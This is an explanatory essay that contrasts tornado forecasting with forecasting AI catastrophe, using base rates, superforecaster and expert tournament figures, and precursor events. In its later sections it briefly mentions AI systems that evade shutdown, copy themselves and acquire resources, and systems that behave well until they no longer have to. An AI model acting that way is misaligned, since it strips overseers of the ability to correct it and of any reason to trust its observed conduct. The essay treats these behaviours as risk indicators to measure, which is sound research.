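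Forecasters seem to need the archive because their own sense of how often rare events happen can be wrong. Tornadoes at night in the cool season are unusual even among tornadoes. In *How Forecasters Anticipate Nocturnal, Cool-Season Southeastern Tornado Events*, Nowicki, Klockow and colleagues compared forecasters' conditional probabilities with observed frequencies and found that the two did not match.

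Ensembles help less when the event is very rare. If a tornado-producing storm has a 1% chance, then about 60% of the time none of an ensemble's 50 runs will contain one. Statisticians therefore look in each run for the conditions that favour tornadoes, and use past frequencies to convert these into probabilities. Forecasts of this kind have matched the storm centre's own on many measures, including calibration. Over 130 tornado days between May 2022 and April 2023, the average of five automated systems came a close second to the best of the five, a machine-learning system called Nadocast.

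All of these methods need data on actual tornadoes, from nearby counties if not from the county in question. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past events to use.

### An event with no base rate

There is an old formula for events that have not happened yet, Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen on *n* occasions, and the forecaster had no idea of its probability at the start, then the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* occasions is

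m / (n + m + 1)

AI research got its name at a workshop in 1956, and in the 70 years since, AI has not caused human extinction. For the 74 years from now to 2100, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 74/145, or 51%, chance that it will. But people have existed for at least 200,000 years without any technology wiping them out, and counting those years instead gives 0.04%.

Neither figure is a credible estimate, because the first count includes decades in which AI could do no harm and the second includes the Stone Age. But they show how much depends on the choice of reference class, and forecasters have no record they could use to make that choice. Forecasters also can exist only in a world where people survived, so the absence of extinctions from their own history is weaker evidence of safety than the absence of tornadoes from a county's records.

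The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants for these probabilities anyway. Their median answers in 2022 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Rain forecasters who differed that much would soon find out who was closer, because over 100 similar forecasts one would expect rain three times and the other once or not at all. The extinction question will have at most one outcome, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if that outcome were extinction.

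Members of both groups in the tournament worked first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much. This puzzled the organisers, since rational people who exchange arguments for that long should end up closer to agreement.

The weather evidence makes the tournament participants' continued disagreement less surprising. Forecasters in neighbouring offices agree on a number partly because they start from the same guidance and base rate, and because both know a gauge reading will settle the matter the next day. The tournament's participants shared none of these. A superforecaster who starts from the base rate for extinctions and an expert who starts from the properties of advanced AI can each find the other's arguments sensible and still see no reason to change their starting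 point.

Forecasters' short-run scores don't help to choose between their views about long-run risk, since accuracy on the settled questions was almost unrelated to those views. Similarly, a rain forecaster's scores would not settle a dispute about tornadoes. In Vescio and Thompson's experiment, the same two people on the same afternoons were good at judging whether a tornado would occur but poor at judging how strong it would be.

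### Precursors

When a disaster is too rare to learn from, people often study the events that tend to come before it. Weather forecasters watch for rotation inside thunderstorms, and the nuclear industry studies mishaps. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half of the reactor's core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since run a programme that estimates, for each serious mishap, the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core.

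In AI, the main events that happen often enough to forecast and score are incidents in which a system does real harm, near misses in which somebody prevents the harm, and evaluations in which testers find that a system has a dangerous ability or misbehaves in a staged situation. People already forecast some of these, such as the LEAP panel, which forecasts losses from cybercrime.

One such event may do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose everyone agreed that testers will find a certain dangerous ability by 2030 in 90% of the futures that end in extinction and in 30% of those that don't. If testers find it, then by Bayes' theorem the experts' probability of extinction should rise from 3% to about 8.5% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 1.1%. If they don't, the figures should fall to about 0.4% and 0.05%. Either way, both groups move in the same direction, and the experts'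 figure remains seven or eight times the superforecasters'. Five findings of this strength would take the experts to 88% and the superforecasters to 48%, which is much closer in relative terms. But the findings would have to be independent, and five tests of similar systems in the same year would not be.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions of this kind in a later project with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two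 groups by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

The obvious objection to precursors is that nobody has tested the link between them and a catastrophe. The 90% and 30% in the example are invented, and any real figures would also be matters of opinion. Meteorologists have watched thousands of rotating storms and know what share produce tornadoes, yet about three in four of their tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms. Nuclear engineers have had few meltdowns to study, but they know which safety systems stand between a mishap and a melted core, and they can test how often each pump and valve fails. Forecasters of AI have neither a large record of past cases nor a known set of safety components whose failure rates they can test.

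The link between precursors and catastrophes may also change as people respond to the precursors. A company that learns from a near miss may make the next one less dangerous, so a long list of incidents could go with falling risk. Or people may get used to near misses and relax when nothing terrible follows. Incident counts will also rise as more people use AI and more testers look for trouble, just as more observers produce more tornado reports. A forecaster who correctly predicts the number of incidents has therefore partly predicted how hard people will search. Some routes to catastrophe might give no warning, for instance if a system behaved well until it no longer had to.

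Researchers could test the lower links of the chain by recording whether systems that misbehave in evaluations cause more incidents in the following year, and whether the types of incident that are common when losses are small also produce the large losses. A few years of these records would show whether evaluation results are more like rotation on a radar screen or more like the seasonal forecasters' dry-season probabilities. The last link, from large losses to the end of humanity, would still rest on judgment.
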